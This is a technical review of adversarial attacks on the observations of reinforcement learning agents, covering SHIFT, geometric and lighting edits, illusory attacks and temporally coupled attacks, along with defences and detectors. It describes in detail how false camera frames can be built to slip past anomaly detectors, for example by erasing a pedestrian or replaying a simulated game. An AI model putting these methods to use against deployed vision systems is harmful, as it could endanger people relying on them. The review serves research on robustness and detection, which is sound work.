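Sun and colleagues write that SHIFT "can break all known defenses" and lowers rewards by more than 50% in various environments. They tested it on four Atari games, including Pong and Freeway, as well as the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. The table shows the scores under SHIFT-O, first with attacks at every step and then with attacks at a quarter of steps.

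| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 40.3 | 680 | 13,500 |
| DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 1.2 / 19.6 | −354 / 55.0 | 9.8 / 20.8 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 160 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 27.6 | −375 / 62.2 | 5.4 / 6.7 | 3 / 80 | 480 / 2,820 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 26.8 | −300 / −38.4 | 5.2 / 20.7 | 6 / 66 | 120 / 1,080 |
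| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −20.0 | 10.2 / 20.8 | −335 / 61.4 | 0.9 / 20.7 | 12 / 24 | 1,100 / 920 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −9.2 | 21.8 / 28.0 | −116 / 64.0 | 18.8 / 17.8 | 15 / 32 | 220 / 3,900 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −9.8 | 22.0 / 31.0 | −185 / 65.4 | 20.8 / 22.8 | 20 / 54 | 240 / 4,300 |

When SHIFT-O attacks every step, no defended agent plays well in any environment. The claim is too strong when SHIFT-O attacks only a quarter of the steps. In Doom, DP-DQN then scores 64.0 and even the undefended DQN scores 55.0, compared with 75.4 for an ordinary DQN without an attack. In Freeway, DP-DQN scores 28.0, not far below the 28.8 or 31.2, depending on the version, that it scored without an attack in Sun and Zheng's own tests. A full SHIFT-O attack in Freeway leaves DP-DQN 36% below the unattacked DQN, so the 50% figure does not hold there either.

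The number of false frames an attacker needs varies a lot between games. In Pong, SHIFT-O reduced DMBP's score from 21 to −0.6 by attacking 15% of steps. In Doom, DMBP still scored 65.2 when half the steps were attacked, but fell to −185 when all of them were, with a standard deviation of 232. This wide spread suggests that some runs went well and others failed completely. Doom may tolerate more false frames because an agent that sees the true frame on half the steps can still correct its aim, whereas a missed ball in Pong loses the point whatever the next frame shows.

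The agents in these tests also act on single frames, and the paper doesn't test any with stacked frames. An agent that receives the last four frames together, as many Atari agents do, would still see the pedestrian in the older frames if SHIFT-O altered only the newest.

SHIFT-I does more damage than SHIFT-O in most of the tests. Whether it attacks every step or a quarter of them, every agent scores −20.2 or lower in Pong, 6 or less in BankHeist and 540 or less in RoadRunner. DP-DQN is the weakest of the defended agents in Freeway, scoring 10.6 when every step is attacked and 7.4 when a quarter are. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN score between 19.4 and 20.8 there, close to what an agent gets by always walking forward, so they seem to lose less because they respond less to the screen.

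Oddly, DP-DQN does worse when SHIFT-I steers fewer frames. DMBP shows the same pattern in Freeway, scoring 13.8 when the attack steers 15% of steps and 19.2 when it steers all of them. Most of the damage in Freeway may come from the agent watching the wrong game. Showing the agent a recording of an old game with no steering would test this. If DP-DQN also scored about 10 against the recording, the Freeway result would be weak evidence that the attack's use of Q-values matters. In Doom and AirSim, however, steering more frames did lower DMBP's score.

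SHIFT also works against agents trained with PPO. In the highway driving task, applying SHIFT-O at every step cut the unprotected agent's score from 23.3 to 2.0. An agent protected by DMBP scored 4.4 under the same attack and 16.8 under the norm-bounded attack. When only a quarter of steps were attacked, the DMBP-protected agent scored 15.4 under SHIFT-O and 3.8 under SHIFT-I.

"All known defenses" refers to five methods, which do not include RADIAL-DQN or any smoothed agents. The omission of smoothed agents is more interesting because the certified L2 radius of the smoothed RADIAL-DQN in Freeway is large enough to cover erasing a small car, though the much smaller radii in Pong would not cover moving the ball.

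A certificate against erasing an object proves that the agent takes the same action whether or not the object is in the frame. A car with this certificate would either brake at an empty crosswalk or drive on when someone is crossing. An empty crosswalk in the frame may be real, or an attacker may have erased a pedestrian, and an agent that sees only that frame can't tell which. To brake only when someone is crossing, it needs other evidence, such as earlier frames or a second sensor.

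### What the attacker needs

The paper assumes the attacker has the true state in real time, the agent's policy, every deployed defence and a clean copy of the environment. PGD also needs the true state and the policy. Someone who can write noise of 15/255 into the camera feed can usually replace whole frames without any extra access, so the norm bound is more a hope of the defender than a limit on such an attacker. An attacker who can only put stickers on objects or shine lights at the camera could not use SHIFT to make a pedestrian vanish.

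Speed is a more practical obstacle. SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds to generate a frame on a workstation with a good graphics card, while PGD takes 0.02 seconds. Sun and colleagues consider SHIFT fast enough for real-time use, but a system that checks when its frames arrive might notice the delay. A variant they tested with a standard DDPM took about 5 seconds per frame.

The paper calls SHIFT "policy-agnostic", meaning that the diffusion model needs no retraining for a new victim, but the steering still requires the victim's Q-values and gradients. Other work suggests that attackers can succeed with less access. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe et al., 2026) describes an attack that imitates demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants and needs only limited access to the policy. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box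 Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) also attacks agents whose networks the attacker can't inspect, and keeps its changes within a budget. On one driving task, adversarial training cut the safety cost under random noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but this attack raised the same agents' cost to between 65 and 72. Whether SHIFT could work with a guessed copy of the victim is an open question. SHIFT-I looks like the better candidate because it seems to depend less on steering.

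SHIFT's results also may not show DP-DQN at its weakest. The attacker may know the defence, but the published algorithm takes its gradients from the policy and Q-function and doesn't mention the denoiser separately. If the steering ignores the denoiser, an attack that accounts for it could do even more damage.

### Detecting SHIFT

Sun and colleagues tested two automatic detectors in Freeway that measure the movement between consecutive frames. One raises an alarm when, for three frames in a row, the movement exceeds the median for clean play plus five times its typical deviation. The other, CUSUM, adds up small excesses and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Both detectors caught every noise attack at 15/255, and MinBest even at 1/255. They missed SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I, but they also missed PGD and PA-AD at 1/255 and slight rotations and shifts of the picture.

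Passing these detectors is a modest achievement because they measure only how much brightness moves, and removing a car from the image moves very little. A detector that tracked individual objects would be a harder test for SHIFT-O. Sun and colleagues concede that an agent that knows its environment well enough could notice an object disappearing abruptly, though they consider this difficult in complex scenes.

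SHIFT's low reconstruction errors are weak evidence of stealth because SHIFT minimises the error of the same autoencoder while it generates the frame. The low errors may even make the attack easier to detect. PGD, MinBest and PA-AD all score about 3.45 at 1/255, and such faint noise probably adds little to the error of a clean frame. If clean frames score about 3.4, a detector that flags unusually low errors might catch SHIFT's frames, which score 1.02 and 1.05. This is a guess, because the comparison includes no figure for clean frames, but it would be easy to check by measuring their error.

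A third test used DIRE, a method for recognising images made by diffusion models. DIRE adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model reconstruct it, which it usually does more accurately for generated images than for real ones. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on clean frames and on ordinary diffusion-generated frames. The classifier flagged 97.6% of the ordinary generated frames in Pong and 95.5% in Freeway, but only 3% to 5% of SHIFT's. They suspect that the steering pushes SHIFT's frames away from what the diffusion model would normally produce. But they trained the classifier without any SHIFT frames, and a defender could generate plenty of them. Sun and colleagues describe this test as an initial investigation.

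The paper acknowledges that SHIFT-I has a simpler weakness. A single true frame, for example from a second camera, is enough to reveal that the image sequence is false. The attack therefore suits situations that end quickly, such as a collision.

### The three-way trade-off

Sun and colleagues argue that existing attacks achieve at most two of three properties, and call this a "fundamental trilemma".

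| Attack | Changes what the frame shows | Fits the observed history | Stays close to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, MinBest or PA-AD with a small budget | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

The SHIFT paper doesn't prove that an attack with all three is impossible, and it lists finding a better attack as an open problem. The trade-off makes sense in a game without chance. If the agent has seen only true frames and they fully determine what comes next, any false frame contradicts them.

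Streets are less predictable, so an attacker could hide the pedestrian from the moment they would first come into view and change nothing else. The agent would then see an empty crosswalk, which is a possible history, and each frame would differ from the true one only in a small patch. This attack would have all three properties, at least until something else in the scene reacted to the pedestrian, such as another car braking. SHIFT-O doesn't work this way because it builds each frame from the true history, where the pedestrian is already visible. The trade-off therefore seems to apply to current methods rather than to all possible attacks.

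### Defences and attacks published in 2026

Much of the newer work keeps the norm bound. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) notes that a single L_p-norm set is still the most common way to model perturbations. *CIVA* (2026) studies attacks on agents with visual world models. It includes a comparison attack that is penalized for looking implausible but still clips its changes to a fixed budget.

*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for world models, which are networks that predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. Its theory explicitly excludes changes like SHIFT's. The theory divides all possible images into cells, one around each valid observation. In the standard construction, each cell holds the images closer to that observation than to any other. The attacker may move the image anywhere within its cell, and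 a robust model must make equivalent predictions for the whole cell. The paper proves that this robustness depends on the encoder, which turns the image into a compact internal description. If the encoder does not distinguish images from two cells whose true outcomes differ, no amount of training in the rest of the model can make it robustly accurate.

With L2 distance, a frame changes semantics in Sun and colleagues' sense if it falls in another cell. A perfect model by Rathbun and colleagues' definition would therefore accept SHIFT's picture of an empty crosswalk and correctly predict the result of driving over one. The defence instead protects against faint noise that leaves the picture looking the same to a human but makes the encoder encode it as another state.

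*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2026) addresses false sensor readings that change the apparent situation, such as a drone's spoofed GPS position, but not false camera images.

For images, checking each frame against the model's prediction looks more promising than measuring movement. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tested such a check against norm-bounded attacks on a world model. The check reliably flagged a single false frame but missed about half of the attacks that stayed consistent over time. If the same pattern held for SHIFT, the check would work better against SHIFT-O, which mixes false frames with true ones, than against SHIFT-I. A survey, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), describes the underlying problem, which is that a system's continually updated estimate of its state can still satisfy the detector after it has stopped matching the physical world.

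## Rotations, shifts and lighting changes

SHIFT needs a trained diffusion model and the victim's Q-values to build its false frames. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Ezgi Korkmaz made Atari agents fail with simple image edits, such as rotating the frame by a degree or two. These edits use no information about the agent's network or the state of the game. Most of them also fall outside the usual norm balls, so the guarantees of defences like SA-DQN do not cover them.

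### Six ways to alter a frame

The lighting change multiplies every pixel by a contrast α and adds a brightness β:

ŝ(i, j) = α · s(i, j) + β

The other five rotate the frame about its centre, shift it by a pixel or two, tilt its perspective, add image compression artefacts, or blur it by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

To measure how visible each change was, Korkmaz used LPIPS, one of the similarity measures from the SHIFT tests:

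LPIPS(s, ŝ) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (y_l(s) − y_l(ŝ))‖²

Here y_l holds an image-recognition network's normalised activations at one position (h, w) of layer l, w_l gives each feature a fixed weight, and H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width. The comparison attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that alters the agent's preferred action.

The results for agents trained without a defence, averaged over ten runs, include these:

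| Change | Pong: setting | Pong: score | Pong: LPIPS | BankHeist: setting | BankHeist: score | BankHeist: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner attack | | −20.8 | 0.613 | | 15 | 0.066 |
| Brightness and contrast | α = 1.7, β = 40 | −21.0 | 0.219 | α = 1.2, β = 40 | 17 | 0.031 |
| Blur | 3 × 3 | −21.0 | 0.035 | 5 × 5 | 18 | 0.167 |
| Rotation | 3° | −20.6 | 0.102 | 1.4° | 2 | 0.052 |
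| Shift (across, down) | 2, 1 | −21.0 | 0.246 | 1, 1 | 13 | 0.049 |
| Perspective | Corner moves 3 | −20.9 | 0.014 | Corner moves 1 | 1 | 0.040 |
| Compression artefacts | | −19.4 | 0.251 | | 17 | 0.024 |

Every change in the table severely degrades the agent's play. The simple changes have a lower LPIPS than the Carlini-Wagner attack in 27 of 30 cases across the five games. Korkmaz concludes that agents are fragile in many directions, and that an attacker doesn't need an optimiser to find them.

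The claim that these changes are harder to see than adversarial noise is weaker, because the noise in the comparison was unusually visible. PGD at 1/255 also makes an undefended DQN lose every point in Pong, and Sun and colleagues measured an LPIPS of only 0.0018 for such noise in Freeway. The games differ, but noise that faint would probably have been harder to see than these changes in most of the comparisons.

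Some of the lighting changes are also obvious. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the Pong setting turns a brightness of 100 into 210. The Riverraid setting, α = 2.4 and β = −275, turns every pixel below about 115 black. The perspective change in Pong is better evidence that a subtle change can defeat the agent, since it has the lowest LPIPS in that game and the agent still loses almost every point.

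### Why a one-pixel shift leaves the norm ball

Shifting a frame by one pixel replaces each pixel with its neighbour, so the L∞ size of the change is the largest difference between neighbouring pixels in the direction of the shift. The difference between neighbours may be tiny on a smoothly shaded wall, but at a sharp edge it is the full contrast between the object and its background.

If the frame shifts one pixel to the right, a 10 × 10 object that differs from its background by 0.5 uncovers a column of ten pixels on its left and covers ten new ones on its right. Those 20 pixels each change by 0.5, and no other pixel around the object changes. The L∞ size of the shift is 0.5, the same as for erasing the object and well above every budget in the DP-DQN tests. Moving the object to the other side of the screen would also give 0.5, so the L∞ distance can't distinguish a harmless one-pixel shift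 from a false position.

The L2 length does grow with the distance moved, from √(20 × 0.5²) ≈ 2.24 for the nudge to 7.07 once the object has moved ten pixels or more. But a shift moves everything in the frame at once. In a Freeway-like frame with ten cars of 3 × 3 pixels and the same contrast, a one-pixel shift has a length of 3.87, more than twice the radius of 1.6 that smoothing certified for RADIAL-DQN.

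A rotation resembles a shift that grows towards the edges of the frame. A one-degree rotation moves the corners of an 84 × 84 frame by about one pixel and the middle of each side by 0.7 pixels, and leaves the centre in place.

Lighting changes can fall within or exceed an attack budget, depending on their size. Brightening the whole frame by one level is a valid attack at a budget of 1/255, so SA-DQN's certificates in Pong cover it, but brightening it by four levels exceeds that budget.

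### What robust training does to these changes

Korkmaz applied the same settings to agents trained with the SA penalty and with RADIAL. The table gives the share of its score that each agent lost, calculated as (clean score − altered score)/(clean score − lowest possible score).

| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | BankHeist: SA | BankHeist: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | Pong: SA | Pong: RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
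| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 88% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | 98% | 0.3% | 99% | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Shift | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perspective | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Compression artefacts | 98% | 96% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

These figures don't show that ordinary agents are more robust, because nearly every agent collapses and the one clear success is the SA-trained agent in BankHeist, which blur hardly affects. The case for ordinary training comes from a separate experiment in which Korkmaz varied the strength of four changes: brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. The robustly trained agents lost more over wide ranges. For example, a β between 3.1 and 20 ruined the robustly trained agent's play but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent's.

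That example seems to conflict with earlier tests. If contrast stays the same, brightening a frame by four levels is within the 5/255 bound of the PGD attack, and RADIAL-DQN scored a perfect 21 in Pong under that attack. The two results may come from different games or training runs. If they don't, PGD failed to find one of the simplest changes within its bound.

Korkmaz suggests an explanation based on spatial frequency, or how rapidly brightness varies across the picture. Adversarial noise adds fine, high-frequency detail, while changes of lighting and geometry mostly alter the coarser structure. Training against the noise could teach an agent to ignore fine detail and depend more on the coarse structure. The SA-trained agent's resistance to blur would fit this, because blur removes fine detail. However, the measurements are only of the images, so they do not show what the agents rely on.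 A follow-up, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), again reports that certified adversarial training limits how well agents generalise.

### DP-DQN and DMBP under the same changes

Sun and colleagues tested several defences against milder versions of these changes. They tested DP-DQN only against the rotation and the shift, and only in Freeway.

| Change | Pong: DQN | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: DMBP | Freeway: DQN | Freeway: SA-DQN | Freeway: DMBP | Freeway: DP-DQN |
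|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 | |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 | |
| Rotation, 1° | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| Shift, 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 | 26.8 |

DP-DQN scores 27.2 under the rotation and 26.8 under the shift. The version tested was probably DP-DQN-F, which averaged 31.2 without an attack in Sun and Zheng's tests. If so, each change lowers its score by about four points, although it was not designed to defend against either.

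But the undefended DQN scores 26.6 and 26 under the same two changes, so DP-DQN finishes less than a point ahead. DP-DQN loses fewer points than the DQN, but it also starts below the DQN's 34.1. Much of its apparent resistance may reflect how little a one-pixel error matters in Freeway. Pong would be a better test, because the same changes reduce an undefended agent's score there to −20 or −21. DMBP, the diffusion defence that uses past observations, holds up well in Pong, but the comparison has no Pong scores for DP-DQN.

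The rotation changed 26.9% of DP-DQN's actions in Freeway, more than the 22.8% that SHIFT-O changed, yet SHIFT-O reduced the score to 21.8. SHIFT-O searches for changes that cause harmful mistakes, whereas the rotation is applied regardless of its effect. An attacker who chose a new angle and shift for each frame might therefore do more damage. The attacker would not need gradients, because 61 angles and 25 small shifts give only 1,525 combinations to try on the network.

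The table only partly supports Korkmaz on SA-DQN. SA-DQN scores lower than the ordinary DQN under rotation and shift in Freeway, but higher under blur and lighting changes in both games.

### Attack or ordinary variation

Sun and colleagues object that Korkmaz's larger changes, such as a 3° rotation in Pong, are easy for a person to see. They also argue that these changes barely alter the frame's meaning, because the ball keeps its distance from the paddles. That is true of a shift, but a 3° rotation changes the apparent height of a ball 40 pixels from the paddle by about two pixels relative to it. The error shrinks as the ball approaches, so an agent that kept watching could correct it.

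Even a shift might count as a change of meaning under their geometric definition. In Freeway, the valid frame nearest to a shifted one could be a frame in which every car is actually one pixel further along.

Visibility matters less if nobody is watching the agent's input. A loose camera mount can produce a fixed tilt without any attacker, and a designer can reasonably expect training to cover it. *RobustVLA* (2025) takes this view and tests robot policies on images shifted by up to 30% of their size and rotated by up to 30°. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise classes a moved camera as a change in how states produce observations.

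The usual remedy is data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images. There is direct evidence that it helps a diffusion defence. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned DMBP's diffusion model on random rotations and shifts, the protected agent scored 20 in Pong under a 3° rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other. For image classifiers, *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) searched for the smallest transformation that fooled the network, and found that fine-tuning on these worst cases improved the network's invariance.

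Augmentation mainly helps with the kinds of change it includes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* reports that SVEA, a method that stabilises Q-learning on augmented images, was among those whose performance fell sharply in simulated robot-hand tasks as the camera moved further from its training position. PIE-G, another method for visual generalisation, coped fairly well with new colours and backgrounds but also did much worse when the camera moved.

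*MDP Playground* (2019) found that shifts were the hardest image transformation for agents in its toy tasks, with the strongest effect in DQN. A DQN's convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere in the image, so they recognise a ball wherever it is, but its later layers have separate weights for each position. The network needs separate weights because the right move in Pong depends on where the ball is.

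Standard training often leaves agents dependent on lighting and colour as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) found that DQN and two other algorithms performed worse, to varying degrees, in Atari games with altered colours or objects. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users* (2026), agents trained on a pointing task were most robust if the target stayed darker than the background, as in training. Those trained with pure black objects were especially brittle, plausibly because black pixels enter the network as zeros, so the weights on them have no effect until a lighting change makes them all take effect at once.

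Even with good augmentation, an agent has only been shown to cope with the alterations someone sampled. If an attacker can pick the worst angle for each frame, the agent should be scored against that choice. The DMBP test used only one angle and one shift, so it did not measure this.

### Certificates for geometric changes

A certificate could rule out attacks at every angle in a range, but it is harder to compute than one for an L∞ ball. The ball gives each pixel its own interval. Rotating an image moves thousands of pixels together along curved paths, and *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that the resulting set of images has no such simple linear description. The DeepG method therefore computes a larger, simpler set containing every image that a range of angles or shifts can produce, and a verifier checks the network on that set.

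In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), Yang, Laurel and colleagues made verification fast enough to use during training. Their verifier ran 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, and they also used it to verify a network for autonomous driving. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) evaluates large ImageNet classifiers under combinations of rotation, shift and scaling.

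No published certificate of this kind appears to exist for a Q-network. Existing guarantees use other threat sets. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calculates lower bounds on a DQN's Q-values under bounded perturbations and chooses the action with the highest bound. *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (2021) proves that the best action stays the same within a certain L_p distance, but its CLEVER-Q score only estimates that distance statistically.

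A certificate against whole-pixel shifts would be easy to obtain. An attacker limited to two pixels in each direction can produce only 25 frames, including the original. A researcher could run an ordinary DQN on all 25 at every step of a game and check that the action never changes. This certificate would be exact and need far fewer passes than the 10,000 per frame that CROP uses, but it would have to specify what fills the empty border after a shift. Rotations would still need bounds because the angle can take any value. DP-DQN would need a statistical certificate because its purifier is random.

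Another option is to build the invariance into the agent's input. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, describe each object by its position relative to the player. If the whole scene moves by t, the relative position stays the same:

(p_object + t) − (p_player + t) = p_object − p_player

The agent therefore behaves identically wherever the scene appears, without extra training. On altered versions of Atari games, these agents lost 4% of their performance, compared with 30% for the same network with absolute positions. The agents learned with PPO, but the change affects only the input, so a Q-network could use it too.

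The proof starts from a list of objects, which the Atari experiments read directly from the game's memory. With camera images, the proof would hold only if the object detector worked on the shifted image. It also assumes that all the objects move together, so an attacker who moves only the ball still changes the agent's input.

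## Illusory and temporally coupled attacks on the observation sequence

An agent that remembers its earlier observations can check whether each new one follows from them. In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues designed attacks that pass this check. An illusory attack keeps the whole sequence of false observations as probable, or nearly as probable, as it would be without an attack. Temporally coupled attacks also constrain the sequence, but they do so by keeping each perturbation inside the norm ball and close to the previous one.

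### How much any detector could find

Suppose the agent keeps a record τ of everything it observes and does in a game. Let ρ(τ) be the probability of that record without an attack, and ρ_ν(τ) its probability under an attack ν. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) = Σ_τ ρ(τ) log [ρ(τ)/ρ_ν(τ)]

An illusory attack lowers the agent's return as much as possible while keeping this divergence at or below a limit ε_KL. In a perfect illusory attack, the divergence is 0 even though the attacker still shows the agent false observations.

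The divergence limits how well any test on the record can detect an attack. If a test raises a false alarm in 3% of normal games and the divergence is 0.01, it can catch at most about 6% of attacked games. Pooling ten such games raises the limit to about 17%. Under a perfect attack, the limit stays at 3% however many games the agent pools, so the test does no better than guessing.

The agent can't expose a perfect attack by trying an unusual action, because the attacker sees the action and can show the agent the result that action would normally have. Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that a deployed agent judges its reward from its own observations. An agent that received its true score separately would have evidence of the attack that the divergence doesn't measure.

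### A perfect attack on a one-step game

Franzmeyer and colleagues give an example with two starting states, which have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent observes the state and picks one of two actions, and the game ends. Without an attack, its average return is 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state lowers this to 0, but the agent then observes state 1 in two thirds of games instead of one third. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.23, and an observer who watched enough games would notice the change.

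The perfect attack lies less often:

| True state | State shown | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | Wrong |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | Wrong |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | Right |

The agent now observes state 1 in a third of games and state 2 in the rest, the same frequencies as without an attack. Its return is 1/6, which is 1/6 higher than if the attacker did not have to stay undetectable. These returns are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, 0.5 for the right action in state 2, and 0 for a wrong action in either state.

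If the two states were equally likely, the attacker could swap them every time without changing how often the agent sees each one. In a game without chance, the agent's actions would fully determine what it should see, so no perfect attack would exist.

### Four control tasks

The main experiments use CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and three other simulated control tasks. The agents observe lists of measurements, not images. In all four tasks the starting states are symmetric about a central point, so a mirrored start is as likely as the real one. The perfect attack shows the agent the mirror image of its true starting state. It then simulates the task from that false start, using the agent's actions, and shows the agent the results.

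The agent then balances a simulated pole, and the same movements knock over the real one. After the first step, the attacker doesn't need to see the true state. The attack requires an accurate simulator but no training.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained illusory attacks by reinforcement learning. The attacker earns reward for harming the agent and pays a penalty proportional to

‖o_t − p(o_{t−1}, a_{t−1})‖²

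where o_t is the observation it shows, and p predicts that observation from the previous false one and the agent's last action. The weight on the penalty rises whenever the recent average exceeds the limit. For a fair comparison with ordinary attacks, the researchers also kept these trained attacks within an L2 budget at each step.

The agents had a detector that learns the normal dynamics from unattacked games. The researchers applied a CUSUM rule to its anomaly scores, as in the SHIFT tests, and tuned the rule to a false alarm rate of about 3%. The table gives the average return, followed by the share of games the detector flagged. The ordinary attack is also trained by reinforcement learning, but without a penalty for being detectable.

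| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack, budget 0.2 | Trained illusory attack, budget 0.2 | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 / 3.2% | 9.3 / 100% | 11.0 / 3.7% | 30.1 / 3.1% |
| Pendulum | −189 / 3.2% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 3.6% | −1,205 / 3.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3.1% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 5.9 / 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 / 2.8% | −762 / 95.6% | −261 / 1.6% | 679 / 3.1% |

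Both kinds of illusory attack greatly reduce the agent's return in three of the four tasks, while the detector flags them at close to its false-alarm rate. In Hopper, the perfect illusory attack removes only 29% of the return, so an undetectable attack can still be weak.

The low detection rates of the trained attacks are weaker evidence than those of the perfect ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the limit for each task according to what this particular detector could pick up. CartPole is also deterministic after the start, so a detector that simulated its physics exactly could find any deviation. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of normal games but none of the attacked ones. The false observations were apparently too regular, and a detector that also flagged unusually low anomaly scores might catch them.

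The researchers also calculated scores that treat an attack as doing no damage in any game the detector flags. By that measure, the illusory attacks do much better than ordinary ones. But the ordinary attack in CartPole ends the game after about nine steps, so an alarm may come too late to keep the pole from falling.

### Ten human observers

Ten graduate-level students watched a video of normal play in Pendulum and CartPole, and then 42 short clips. For each clip, they said whether the system was the same as in the first video. They said it was different in 81% of clips under the ordinary trained attack, 32% under the illusory attack, and 34% with no attack, so they could not tell the illusory attack from normal play.

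This study of ten people found no difference, but it may have been too small to detect one. The CartPole clips were also only ten frames long. Someone who watched for longer, or who knew what an attack might look like, could do better.

### Robust training and larger budgets

Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that detection matters because robust training fails against large perturbations. They tested the defences Policy Smoothing, which adds noise, and ATLA, which alternates between training an agent and training an attacker. The figures are percentages of the greatest possible damage under the ordinary trained attack.

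| L2 budget | No defence | Smoothing | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 87 | 72 | 79 |

Smoothing helps a good deal at the smaller budget and much less at the larger one. The paper's text reports an average improvement of 61% at a budget of 0.05, but this seems to be a mistake. A second, weaker attack did 3% of the possible damage to the undefended agent and 64% to the smoothed one, so smoothing increased the damage by 61 percentage points.

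The comparison doesn't include illusory attacks, so it doesn't show how these robust agents would perform against one. A certificate for an L2 budget of 0.2 would cover the trained illusory attacks, which stay within that budget, but not the perfect attack, which has no such restriction.

### Images

Sun and colleagues object that the illusory approach "does not scale to high-dimensional image input". Estimating the probability of a whole sequence is hard even when each observation contains few measurements. According to Franzmeyer and colleagues, the error of a standard estimate from N samples shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)), where d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error would take 2.4 times as many samples if d is 1, 38 times as many if d is 17, and 2^1765 times as many if d is 7,056, the number of pixels in an Atari frame.

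The objection is weaker for perfect attacks, which need a simulator but no estimate. An attacker could start a second copy of Pong from a different random start, pass the agent's moves to it, and show the agent the copy's screen. Every frame would be genuine, so DP-DQN's purifier would have nothing to remove. The agent would play the second game well while missing the ball in the real one, though neither paper tests this.

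A street has no second copy to run, so SHIFT-I generates its imaginary sequence with a diffusion model instead of a simulator.

### Perturbations that change slowly

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, start from the observation that real disturbances usually persist. A wind that blows hard from one side now will probably not blow hard from the other side a moment later. With p_t = s̃_t − s_t for the perturbation at step t, a temporally coupled attack has to satisfy two conditions:

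‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε_c

The first condition keeps the perturbation inside the usual norm ball, and the second limits how much it can change in one step. Two perturbations inside the ball differ by at most 2ε, so the second condition has no effect once ε_c reaches 2ε. Liang and colleagues mostly set ε_c to ε/5. With an L∞ budget of 15/255, this would let each pixel's perturbation change by up to 3/255 per step, so going from +15/255 to −15/255 would take at least ten steps.

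Every coupled attack is also an ordinary attack within the same budget, so the best coupled attack can't do more damage than the best ordinary one. In tests, however, the coupled attacks that are found sometimes do more damage than the ordinary ones. Liang and colleagues attacked an agent trained with WocaR, the group's earlier method, and found that the attack did well at ε_c = 0.02 but became weaker as they relaxed the limit. The attackers with looser limits must have missed stronger attacks that were available to them, probably because good attacks are easier to find in a narrower search. Scores under ordinary PA-AD, the attack that plans ahead, can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is.

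In the researchers' pictures, the WocaR-trained robot keeps its balance under ordinary attacks but tends to fall to one side under temporally coupled ones. A steady push in one direction is harder to correct than pushes that alternate and partly cancel out.

### GRAD

Their defence, GRAD (Game-theoretic Response approach for Adversarial Defense), trains a growing collection of agents and attackers:

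1. Play every agent against every attacker and record the average returns in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game and find an equilibrium, which assigns a probability to each agent and each attacker.
3. Train a new agent against attackers drawn with those probabilities.
4. Train a new attacker against agents drawn in the same way.
5. Add both to the collection and repeat.

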